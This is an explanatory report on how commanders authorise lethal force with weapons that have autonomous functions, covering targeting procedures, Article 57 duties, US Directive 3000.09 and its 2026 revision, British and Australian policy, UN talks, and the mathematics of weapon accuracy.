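# How commanders decide to authorise lethal force when weapons have autonomous functions

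## How a commander authorises lethal force

Engagement authority is the power to approve an attack on a target. In most modern armed forces, a named commander holds this authority or delegates it to a subordinate, and the people who fire the weapon need approval first, except in self-defence. Before approving an attack, the commander weighs the tactical situation (who and what is at the target and around it), how the weapon performs, and the unit's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). TTPs are the written and trained methods for using the weapon, including precautions against its known faults. Automation affects all three, because some weapons select a target after launch, when the commander has already approved the attack, and because software may have proposed the target before the commander heard of it.

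In November 2017 Amandeep Singh Gill, then chair of the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, asked states whether such weapons could fit within existing military command and control. The US delegation said they could. It said commanders authorise lethal force based on their understanding of the tactical situation, within their rules of engagement and international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in armed conflict). The International Committee of the Red Cross reproduced this account on its blog (ICRC, 2019). How far the US answer holds depends on how commanders authorise force with ordinary weapons.

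### Who may approve an attack

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* defines target engagement authority as the authority "granted to a Commander to approve target engagement". An annex to the operation plan lists who holds it. If the plan permits, a holder may delegate it after considering the type of target, the level of risk, the weapons involved and the collateral damage that the attack may cause. The alliance generally delegates control as low as is reasonably possible, because a headquarters far from the fighting can rarely respond as fast as a target can move.

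Many decisions come before the question reaches that commander. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), a policy report, distinguishes three levels of command. Strategic commanders turn a political aim into military objectives, operational commanders turn those objectives into tasks, and tactical commanders direct the units and weapons that engage the enemy. The report compares the process to an iceberg, with the firing of the weapon as the visible tip and the many earlier decisions under the water.

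Many of those earlier decisions reach subordinates through rules of engagement, which are orders that state when, against whom and with whose approval troops may use force. According to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for US military lawyers, these rules keep US actions from provoking unwanted escalation and can also grant or withhold authority to use particular weapons or tactics. A battalion commander might therefore be free to fire mortars at a position but need a superior's approval before an aircraft bombs it. Rules of engagement may be stricter than the law, and in NATO they may never permit more than the law does.

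Expected civilian harm is the most common reason for sending a decision back up the chain of command. Before a strike, a trained analyst prepares a collateral damage estimate (CDE), a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian objects. The US method described by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) sorts possible attacks into levels 1 to 5 according to the weapon's effects and what lies within their reach. For a given operation, the president or the secretary of defense could set a casualty threshold called the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. If the estimate exceeded that threshold, the attack became "CDE 5-High" and automatically counted as a sensitive target, which needed special review and approval. For example, if the cutoff was three and the estimate was four, the commander on the spot could no longer decide alone. An attack with a low casualty estimate could also count as sensitive,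 for instance if the weapon's effects might cross a border or release pollution. Such decisions go to someone more senior because that person is better placed to judge the political and strategic consequences and to answer for them.

Commentators disagree about how much the cutoff value should decide. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) includes it among the devices that turn a legal and moral judgement into arithmetic. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended it in Defense Daily, arguing that it forces commanders to discuss civilian casualties when they might otherwise not. The US military had already removed the value from its doctrine in 2018. The two positions are closer than they look, because a threshold is useful when it sends a case to a higher authority and harmful when a commander treats any figure below it as permission. NATO requires the commander to decide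 whether the expected harm would be excessive for the particular target, even when it falls within approved levels of collateral damage.

### Planned attacks and targets that appear

Most of the formal process is for deliberate, or planned, targeting. Staff work through six phases: they set objectives, develop and validate targets, compare the available weapons, bring a prioritised list to the commander, carry out the attacks and assess the results. In the fourth phase, the US joint force commander approves, rejects or amends the list. A single decision can therefore cover many attacks, some of them days away.

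Dynamic targeting covers targets missing from the plan, either because analysts knew about them but did not select them in time or because nobody foresaw them. It usually takes place within the current 24 hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) lists the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

First, a sensor or patrol detects a possible target, and staff decide whether to pursue it, discard it or enter it on the no-strike list, the register of protected places. To "fix" it, they focus more sensors on it, locate it precisely enough for a weapon, and obtain positive identification by observing and analysing characteristics such as its appearance, its electronic emissions or its response to a friend-or-foe signal. NATO adds that positive identification provides "reasonable certainty" that the object is a valid military objective, and divides it into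 function (what the object is) and location. Next, operators track the target, and if they lose it they normally return to fixing it. The decision comes in the fourth step, which is also called "target". Staff validate the target against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement, choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage and clear the airspace, and the person with engagement authority approves or refuses the strike. Only then does the order go to a crew, who keep checking for changes until they release the weapon. Afterwards, someone assesses what the weapon hit. This first assessment does not normally justify another strike, although a confirmed miss may.

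The steps can overlap, sometimes almost completely. When a single aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that finding and fixing a target may happen nearly at once, with a much shorter approval process. Pressure to shorten the sequence therefore predates the current debates about AI.

NATO uses the term "combat engagement" for action too immediate for either procedure. Self-defence also has its own rules, and troops under fire need not wait for a targeting board.

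### Where the commander's information comes from

The commander learns the tactical situation from troops in contact, aircrew, drones, intercepted signals, and the intelligence staff who combine these sources. Some of this information is seconds old, but some, such as a building's function as recorded in a database, may be months old. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction of 2015 lists faults that reviewers should look for in entries on the no-strike list, including wrong coordinates, several names for one site, and buildings in the wrong category. It also warns that some satellite imagery is too coarse to plot protected sites reliably in automated tools, and that slow circulation of changes to the list raises the risk to civilians. When a commander is told that there is no protected site near the target, there may still be one that nobody has entered correctly.

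Engineers and testers measure a weapon's accuracy, reliability and effects, and specialists called weaponeers use the results to match a munition and fuze to a target. The figures behind US collateral damage estimates combine test data, observations from combat and physics-based computer models, all of which vary. The US instruction on these estimates says commanders should not mistake them for "ground truth" or an exact science. It also calls them perishable. For example, an estimate that was sound at noon may be wrong by 12:30 because a market has opened. NATO has no estimation method of its own and uses the American one. The states that own the weapons usually keep the technical data, so a multinational staff may lack figures that the weapon's operators have.

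TTPs have the weakness that they change more slowly than the tactical picture. Military services write them, units train on them, and revisions take years. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), for example, carries publication numbers for the US Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force, and only authorised readers may see it. Other procedures govern collateral damage analysts. According to a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026), a US analyst qualifies in five days, including twelve hours of practical exercises, under an instruction dated July 2024.

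Procedures also shape the options that staff put forward. A delayed fuze can bury the explosion and contain the fragments, a different approach heading can make a miss less likely to hit houses, and moving the aimpoint a few metres can avoid damaging a wall. Each technique rests on assumptions, and under the 2015 instruction someone had to tell the commander about those assumptions and their uncertainties. The commander seldom sees raw data and instead receives a summary, whose quality depends on staff knowing which doubts to pass on.

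### A unit under fire asks for an air strike

An invented example illustrates how the US steps work together. A platoon at the edge of a village comes under machine-gun fire from a two-storey house. The platoon leader cannot move and asks for an air strike. The battalion commander has the authority to approve one if the expected civilian harm is low.

The platoon leader reports where the platoon is, where the fire is coming from and whether anyone has seen civilians. A soldier trained to direct aircraft passes on the coordinates of the house. The intelligence officer gives the commander ten minutes of drone video and a note that a family lived there in the spring. Another staff member checks the no-strike list and finds a school 200 metres away. The collateral damage analyst reports that a large bomb would reach the neighbouring houses and that a smaller one with a delayed fuze probably would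 not. An air officer reports which aircraft can arrive in time and what weapons it carries, and the legal adviser confirms that the rules of engagement allow the attack.

All this may take a few minutes, and the commander may have to do without some of it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the estimation method does not limit the right of self-defence, including for troops in contact with the enemy, though the force should not exceed what a decisive response requires. The commander is therefore likely to have the least information when troops most need a quick answer.

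The commander has to take a good deal on trust. The platoon may have pointed at the wrong house, and the family may have come back and be in the cellar, where no drone can see them. The school's coordinates may be wrong, and the bomb may fall short. But the commander knows which house will be hit, with which weapon and roughly when. The aircrew will look at the same house just before release and can call off the attack if a child walks out. Under NATO doctrine, an attack should stop if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

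### The same decision with a loitering munition

Suppose instead that the threat is a group of mobile rocket launchers somewhere behind a ridge. The unit has a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead, circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. This one has software that recognises a class of vehicle. The commander can send it to search a square five kilometres on each side for forty minutes and attack the first launcher it detects. Nobody will confirm the target before the dive.

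With the house, staff had found, fixed and tracked the target before the commander approved anything. Here the commander approves first, and the munition finds and fixes the individual vehicle later. NATO's positive identification has two components, function and location. The commander has specified the function (rocket launcher) but has only an area of 25 square kilometres, not a specific location. Somebody must therefore answer questions before launch that the aircrew could have answered on the way in.

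*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), identifies three areas in which states have sought control over these weapons: the weapon's parameters, the environment of use, and the interaction between human and machine during use. The commander's questions cover the same three areas.

The commander needs to know what the weapon's software responds to. A crane truck or fuel tanker may have the same outline as a launcher, and a real launcher may be a burnt-out wreck or a captured vehicle that friendly troops are driving. The commander also needs to know how often the software mistakes one of these for a target, and whether anyone has tested it in the terrain and weather where it will be used, against vehicles under camouflage nets.

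The commander then asks which roads cross the search area, who uses them, and whether any friendly units are due to enter it within the next forty minutes. The collateral damage estimate is particularly difficult because the method starts from an aimpoint, and there is none at launch. When a building had several aimpoints, the 2015 US method used the worst one's estimate for the whole building. By analogy, a cautious commander would judge the search box by its worst spot, perhaps a launcher parked beside a clinic, and would often have to shrink the box or give up the mission. A less cautious one would go by the average and accept that the weapon might strike beside the clinic. Estimates also go out of date, so the information behind them is oldest in the last minutes of the search.

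Finally, the commander must ask what anyone can still do after launch. An operator may be able to watch a video feed and call off the munition. The commander also needs to know whether the munition will keep searching or break off if the enemy jams the link, and where it will come down if it finds nothing. With the bomb, a pilot could deal with surprises as they came, but here the commander has to think of them beforehand. The decision therefore depends less on what people can see at the target and more on test data and procedures, though a reliable video link would partly reverse this.

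### Three kinds of automation

Whether this munition counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how the unit uses it. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The first US directive on the subject, issued in 2012, used nearly the same definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The munition in the search box fits this definition. If an operator had first selected a particular launcher on a screen and the munition had then homed in on it, the same hardware would have been working as a semi-autonomous weapon system, which attacks only targets or target groups that an operator has selected.

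An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action, but does not itself attack. If such a program had searched a week of satellite images and marked the area behind the ridge as the most likely place for launchers, it would have influenced the attack well before launch, and a human could still have sent an ordinary aircraft to look. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish these systems from autonomous weapons by where they operate in the targeting process and how they cause harm. Autonomous weapons operate in the execution phase, where a false identification can kill directly, while decision-support systems work across several phases and their errors cause harm only when people act on them. Autonomy does not require AI, and Blanchard and Bruun note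 that some classifications of autonomous weapons include landmines.

These distinctions are clearer on paper than in the field. The phrase "target groups" is ambiguous: on a generous reading, a class of vehicle within a set area could count as a group that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* also describes weapons that can already operate fully autonomously but that the US military fields as semi-autonomous by doctrine and policy alone. For a commander approving the use of such a weapon, the label matters less than the mode in which the crew will operate it that day.

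The boundary of decision support is also unclear. Dorsey objects to treating it as a mere tool, because recent conflicts have shown a risk that such software takes over the selection and nomination of targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, goes further and would classify the whole chain of software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. This would have the advantage of bringing the software under weapons policy, but it would also make it harder to see whether a human stood between the recommendation and the attack, which is the most important fact for engagement authority.

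There is no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The US definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. US policy does not forbid the munition in the search box as such. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the UN talks, describes a deliberate choice to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" related to targeting. The directive's wording may soon change, as CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that.

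## What law and military policy require commanders to know

A commander who sends a loitering munition into a search area has to ask what its software recognises, who is using the roads, and whether anyone can call the munition back. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to ask some of these questions, under general rules that apply to every weapon. Military policy adds duties for weapons with autonomous functions, and the United States has published detailed ones.

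### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That phrase covers the holder of engagement authority and much of the staff. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. They must take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers call this last rule the proportionality test.

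To verify a target, a commander needs to know what is there. To choose the less harmful weapon, the commander also needs to know how each one performs, such as how far a bomb's fragments fly. The proportionality test draws on both kinds of information and adds a judgement about how much the target matters. Because the test concerns the harm expected before an attack, a commander does not break the rule merely by killing more civilians than anyone could have expected, but may break it by attacking recklessly even if nobody dies.

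How much a commander must do to verify a target depends on the meaning of "feasible". When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that it understood the word to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign called the duty to verify "high but not absolute". It said a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets, and must direct the force to use its available technical means to identify them. A commander therefore cannot satisfy Article 57 just by honestly assessing the information that staff provide.

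The duty also continues after approval. Like NATO doctrine, the article requires people to stop an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Britain declared that this duty applies only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. The aircrew approaching the house in the earlier example have both. If the loitering munition has no data link, nobody can cancel or suspend its attack after launch, so on the British reading nobody has a duty to do so. Only decisions made before launch can then protect the civilians in the search area.

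Article 57 leaves open whether the munition's launch or its dive counts as the attack. If the launch is the attack, the commander must do everything feasible before launch to ensure that whatever the munition hits will be a military objective. If each dive is a separate attack, a person arguably has to make a judgement closer to the dive. States have not agreed on an answer. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* treats the rules on attacks as obligations on persons, not weapons. For American forces, the munition's recognition of a launcher therefore does not replace the commander's own duty. The commander uses that recognition as a tool and has to judge how reliable it is.

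The United States signed Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions but never ratified it. Even so, the 2023 revision of the Department of Defense Law of War Manual requires US commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

### Judging commanders by what they knew

The best-known case on what a commander could have known is that of General Lothar Rendulic, who commanded German forces retreating through northern Norway in the autumn of 1944. He ordered his troops to destroy the buildings and infrastructure of Finnmark so that pursuing Soviet forces could not use them, but the large-scale pursuit he feared did not follow. In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that, in retrospect, the destruction could well look unnecessary. It convicted him of other charges but acquitted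 him of this one, because the conditions as they appeared to him at the time were enough for him to conclude honestly that he had to act. The case concerned property and older law, but lawyers still cite it for the principle that a court should not judge a commander with hindsight.

Later law requires more of commanders than honesty. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo, of crimes that included a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians. The trial chamber held that an attack is disproportionate if a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander who received a warning and ignored it would fail this test, even if he sincerely believed that the target was empty.

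Several states attached declarations about the information available to commanders when they ratified the protocol. Australia declared that commanders necessarily base their decisions on their assessment of the information from all sources available to them at the relevant time. Britain used similar words but wrote "reasonably available". Austria declared that the information "actually available" at the time of the decision is decisive.

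These small differences could matter with an autonomous weapon. Suppose trials of the munition showed that its software labelled one fuel tanker in twenty as a rocket launcher, but nobody sent the test report to the unit. Under the Austrian wording, a commander might argue that the figure was never available. Under the British wording, a court would probably ask how hard it would have been to get, and under the Galić test it would ask what a reasonably well-informed person would have known. The view of the committee on the NATO bombing also weighs against the commander's argument, since it expected commanders to organise the search for information. No international court appears to have ruled on a commander's ignorance of a weapon's error rate, so the extent of the duty to ask remains unsettled.

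Commanders may also rely on what others tell them, within limits. After NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the committee thought it wrong to hold the aircrew responsible, because someone had given them the wrong target. It also advised against assigning criminal responsibility to senior leaders, because officials of another agency had supplied the wrong information. A commander who acted on a software recommendation might offer the same excuse. It would be stronger if the software had a good record on that kind of target, and weaker if the commander did not know its record.

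### What Directive 3000.09 asks of US commanders

The law leaves states to decide how commanders learn a weapon's limits. The main US instrument for this is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and called the alterations minor clarifications, according to Inside Defense. The directive governs design, testing, fielding and use, but it does not cover mines, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. A program that recommends where to look for launchers therefore falls outside the directive, even though it shapes the attack.

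The directive's central clause requires developers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In its 2018 working paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that the right level may differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. It also argued that direct control is different from judgement. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike that a machine recommends has full control over the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. On this view, what matters is whether the weapon carries out the commander's intention. The paper therefore emphasised weapons that work as expected, trained personnel and clear interfaces. The US delegation had told the expert group that commanders already rely on largely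 the same things.

The Department of Defense requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. The directive sets no numerical standard, such as a maximum rate of false positives, but makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities that include minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, which does not require the lowest possible risk. For a particular mission, the commander will often have to decide what is acceptable.

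Another clause limits time and space. A weapon must complete its attacks within a timeframe and geographic area, and within other relevant constraints, that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. The munition with a forty-minute search and a box of 25 square kilometres therefore may not cross the boundary or search for longer than forty minutes. If jamming has cut the link, it cannot receive further input, so it has to stop. The clause presupposes that the commander's intentions are precise enough for engineers and operators to turn into limits.

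The directive treats tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) as part of what makes a weapon acceptable, and in one case they determine how it is classified. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when their seeker switches on and attacks what it finds. The directive counts these as semi-autonomous if TTPs maximise the probability that the only targets in the seeker's field at that moment are ones an operator has selected. If the crew launches too early, or at a position several minutes out of date, the seeker may switch on over the wrong ship. A commander who approves such a missile therefore relies on the crew's timing as much as on the hardware.

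The military services must also establish training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures, and review them periodically, so that operators and commanders understand how a system's autonomy works and what its limits are, including when an enemy interferes with it. The services must certify that operators have had this training, but the certification requirement does not mention commanders. The officer who approves a system's use may therefore have learned about it only from a briefing.

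Those who authorise an attack must act "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or a functional area, must also use each weapon consistently with its design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures, and with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A commander in a jungle who receives a munition approved for desert warfare therefore has to find out whether that approval covers the jungle.

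The under secretary of defense for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a third senior official must review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before the military fields it. Before fielding, they verify among other things that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, that commanders and operators have adequate training and tactics, techniques and procedures, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change in the algorithms, the intended targets, the environment or the expected countermeasures can trigger a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

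Several kinds of weapon need no senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking materiel, such as incoming missiles. The loitering munition in the search box is not exempt. The directive defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and expressly excludes a general class or a particular model of target, so an operator cannot "select" every launcher in the area at once. If the reviewers have approved the munition only as a semi-autonomous weapon, the combatant commander must get specific approval before anyone uses it in the search box.

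Together, the clauses make the institution responsible for knowing the weapon and the commander responsible for using it as approved. None of them entitles the commander to see the false-positive rate for the target, terrain and weather at hand. The Department of Defense directive requires technologies and data sources to be transparent to "relevant personnel" but does not specify who they are. A unit could therefore comply with every clause while its commander decides whether to authorise force with only a general idea of the weapon's limits and no figures.

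### Doctrine and directive under revision

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine but did not release it. The revision replaces the 2018 publication that set out the steps of dynamic targeting described in the previous section. Bloomberg News gained access to the document, and its account appeared in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* and, with official replies, in NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

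A new chapter on the future of targeting describes an expected move from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This would be a large change for engagement authority, because a commander who now needs reasons to approve an attack would instead have to notice, in time, any reason to stop it. The passages that Bloomberg quoted do not specify which actions AI would initiate, and redirecting a drone's camera is very different from releasing a weapon.

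The same document says the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human ...", and that relying on AI exclusively raises moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not supply. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting warns that automation does not replace human thinking, and holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area whatever tool they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing current practice and the chapter is a forecast, so both can be true, but neither specifies what a commander should check before accepting a machine's proposal.

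In June, the president ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the purpose of the update is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment". It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which are terms closer to engineering than to ethics. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That definition fits a commander who supervises a system better than one who approves each target in advance.

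Other provisions of the memorandum affect what a commander can know. No company may have the ability to disable an AI system that the forces depend on, or modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps keep test results valid, since a weapon whose software has changed since its trials may behave differently from the version tested. The White House also ordered standard test and evaluation methods within 120 days. The accountability section makes commanders answerable for duties concerning censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but adds nothing about what they should know before an attack. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports remarks that come closer to that question. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI determining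 which targets to hit, but that humans would need confidence that it would deliver violence only where they intended.

The 90-day deadline for the new directive passed on 3 September 2026. In late July, Just Security still treated the update as pending, and no replacement seems to have become public by early December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists dates for a planned four-star headquarters for unmanned systems but does not mention a new directive. The department may have issued one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. For now, the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can examine.

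### What Congress may add

Congress may put parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The committee took substantial parts of the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would in effect ban the use of autonomous technology to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgement.

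The committee also tried to specify what the phrase requires. Under its draft, a weapon would have to allow supervision by human operators, include ways to intervene or terminate, have a fail-safe that permits manual control, and give its controllers adequate monitoring data. It would also have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. Read literally, the supervision requirement could exclude a munition that operators cannot communicate with after launch, which the present directive permits if the munition's limits match the commander's intentions. It is hard to predict how strictly the department would interpret these requirements.

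The draft would write the existing senior review into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository may be the most useful part for commanders because it could show what went wrong for other units, which they can't learn from trials run under conditions the testers chose. The Arms Control Association also sees a weakness in the draft's reliance on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department has asked to cut by two-thirds.

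The House version covers recommendation software, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a provision that would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The provision mentions target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendations, all stages at which staff work reaches the commander as a finished summary.

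None of this was law when Congress returned from the November elections. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the full Senate had not yet passed its committee's version. The two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain because control of both chambers was about to change.

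### British and Australian policy

Britain uses a different standard, "context-appropriate human involvement". In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published in June 2022, the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that use AI to identify, select and attack targets without such involvement. People may supervise the weapon in real time or control it through operating limits set beforehand, and they do not have to confirm each target. The loitering munition could therefore be acceptable under British policy too, if its limits are tight enough for the setting.

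The British paper addresses understanding more directly than Article 57 does. One of its five principles requires relevant individuals to have an appropriate understanding of AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and requires designers to build in the means for this. The American principle of traceability is nearly the same and also uses the words "appropriate" and "relevant". Both policies require someone in the chain to understand the system, but neither lists what a commander with five minutes to decide should know about it. In 2023 a House of Lords committee criticised the British government for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon system, and the government declined to adopt one. Without a definition, it is harder to know when the policy applies.

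Australia has described its approach to the UN talks as a "system of control". In this view, human control builds up over a weapon's life, from design and legal review through training and rules of engagement to the targeting process and the assessment afterwards. The commander's approval is one of several layers. This is a realistic picture of how armed forces work, and it resembles the American division of labour between institution and commander. The risk is that people responsible for one layer may assume that a problem has been dealt with in another. For example, the danger to people in crowded areas goes unaddressed if reviewers assume that commanders will avoid those areas, while commanders assume that reviewers have tested the software for them.

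An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, compares the policy formulas of Australia's coalition partners and argues that they rest on the same body of law. It also offers units five draft tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), because the formal doctrine process has not yet released any. An Australian officer working with AI targeting tools could therefore know the law and national policy thoroughly and still have no standard procedure for questioning a machine's recommendation. This gap may matter more in practice than the differences between the allied formulas, although coalition partners would also have to agree on whose approval an attack needs and what information must go with it.

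### What the UN talks have produced

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms. In 2017 the United States explained its view of command to the expert group that is part of these discussions. In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one, humans retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another places these weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. The principles are not binding and do not list what a commander in that chain should know.

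The expert group's 2023 report was more concrete. The group agreed that, to comply with humanitarian law, states should where necessary limit the types of target a system can attack, limit the duration, area and scale of its operation, and give human operators appropriate training and instructions. These measures closely match the clauses on time, space and training in the US directive. The group could agree on them partly because they let each state decide how narrow the limits should be. A forty-minute search over 25 square kilometres might be cautious in a desert but reckless beside a town, and the report gives no limit on time or area for either setting.

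Later drafts combined the rival terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Supporters of meaningful human control could accept "control" and the United States could accept "judgement", its own term, but the two sides would probably interpret the whole phrase differently. A commander who sets a search area and knows the weapon's test results has exercised judgement in the American sense, while a campaigner might conclude that human control ended at launch.

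At the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The result could be a binding protocol, but this is not guaranteed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and noted that a binding instrument was still possible.

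Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a new measure. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and cited a UN General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiating an instrument. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would directly affect commanders, because someone would have to show before each use that the weapon's effects were predictable in those circumstances, which no treaty specifically requires at present.

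Until a new instrument exists, a commander with a loitering munition works under Article 57, national policy and the unit's own procedures, if any. These texts are good evidence of what governments and courts expect, but poor evidence of what commanders do under time pressure or with a jammed link. A directive can require commanders to understand a weapon's limits even if none of them has read the test report. The records that could show what commanders do in practice, such as briefing notes and logs of how a system selected its targets, are mostly secret where they exist.

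## What test data can tell a commander about a weapon

Directive 3000.09 does not guarantee that commanders will get a weapon's error rates. This matters less for an ordinary bomb, because engineers have measured such weapons for decades and weaponeers know how to turn the measurements into advice. Error rates for a weapon that recognises its own targets are harder to obtain and much easier to misread.

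### Accuracy figures for ordinary weapons

Engineers usually express accuracy as circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aimpoint within which half the rounds fall. If a bomb has a CEP of 5 metres, half the bombs land within 5 metres of the aimpoint and half land farther away. To work out how much farther, analysts need an assumption about the pattern of misses. The simplest is a circular normal error with no bias: errors in the two horizontal directions are independent, follow the same bell curve and centre on the aimpoint. If σ is the standard deviation in each direction, the chance that a round lands within a radius R is

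P(R) = 1 − e^(−R²/2σ²)

By definition this chance is one half when R equals the CEP, which makes the CEP about 1.18σ. Replacing σ with the CEP gives a formula that a weaponeer can use directly:

P(R) = 1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²)

With a CEP of 5 metres and a radius of 10 metres, the exponent is −4, so one bomb in sixteen lands outside the circle and about 94% land inside it. The share landing inside rises to 99.8% for a radius of 15 metres and falls to 16% for a radius of 2.5 metres. If only a hit within 2.5 metres would destroy the target, the commander needs a different weapon or several bombs.

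Real weapons depart from this pattern. Artillery shells usually scatter more along the line of fire than across it, and a guided bomb whose guidance fails may land hundreds of metres away, which would be practically impossible under the bell curve. The assumption of no bias can also fail. If the bombs perform to specification but somebody has recorded the target's position 15 metres off, they will cluster around the wrong point, and the chance of one landing within 10 metres of the real target drops from 94% to about 9%. The weapon's test record would not reveal this error, because the fault lies in the intelligence.

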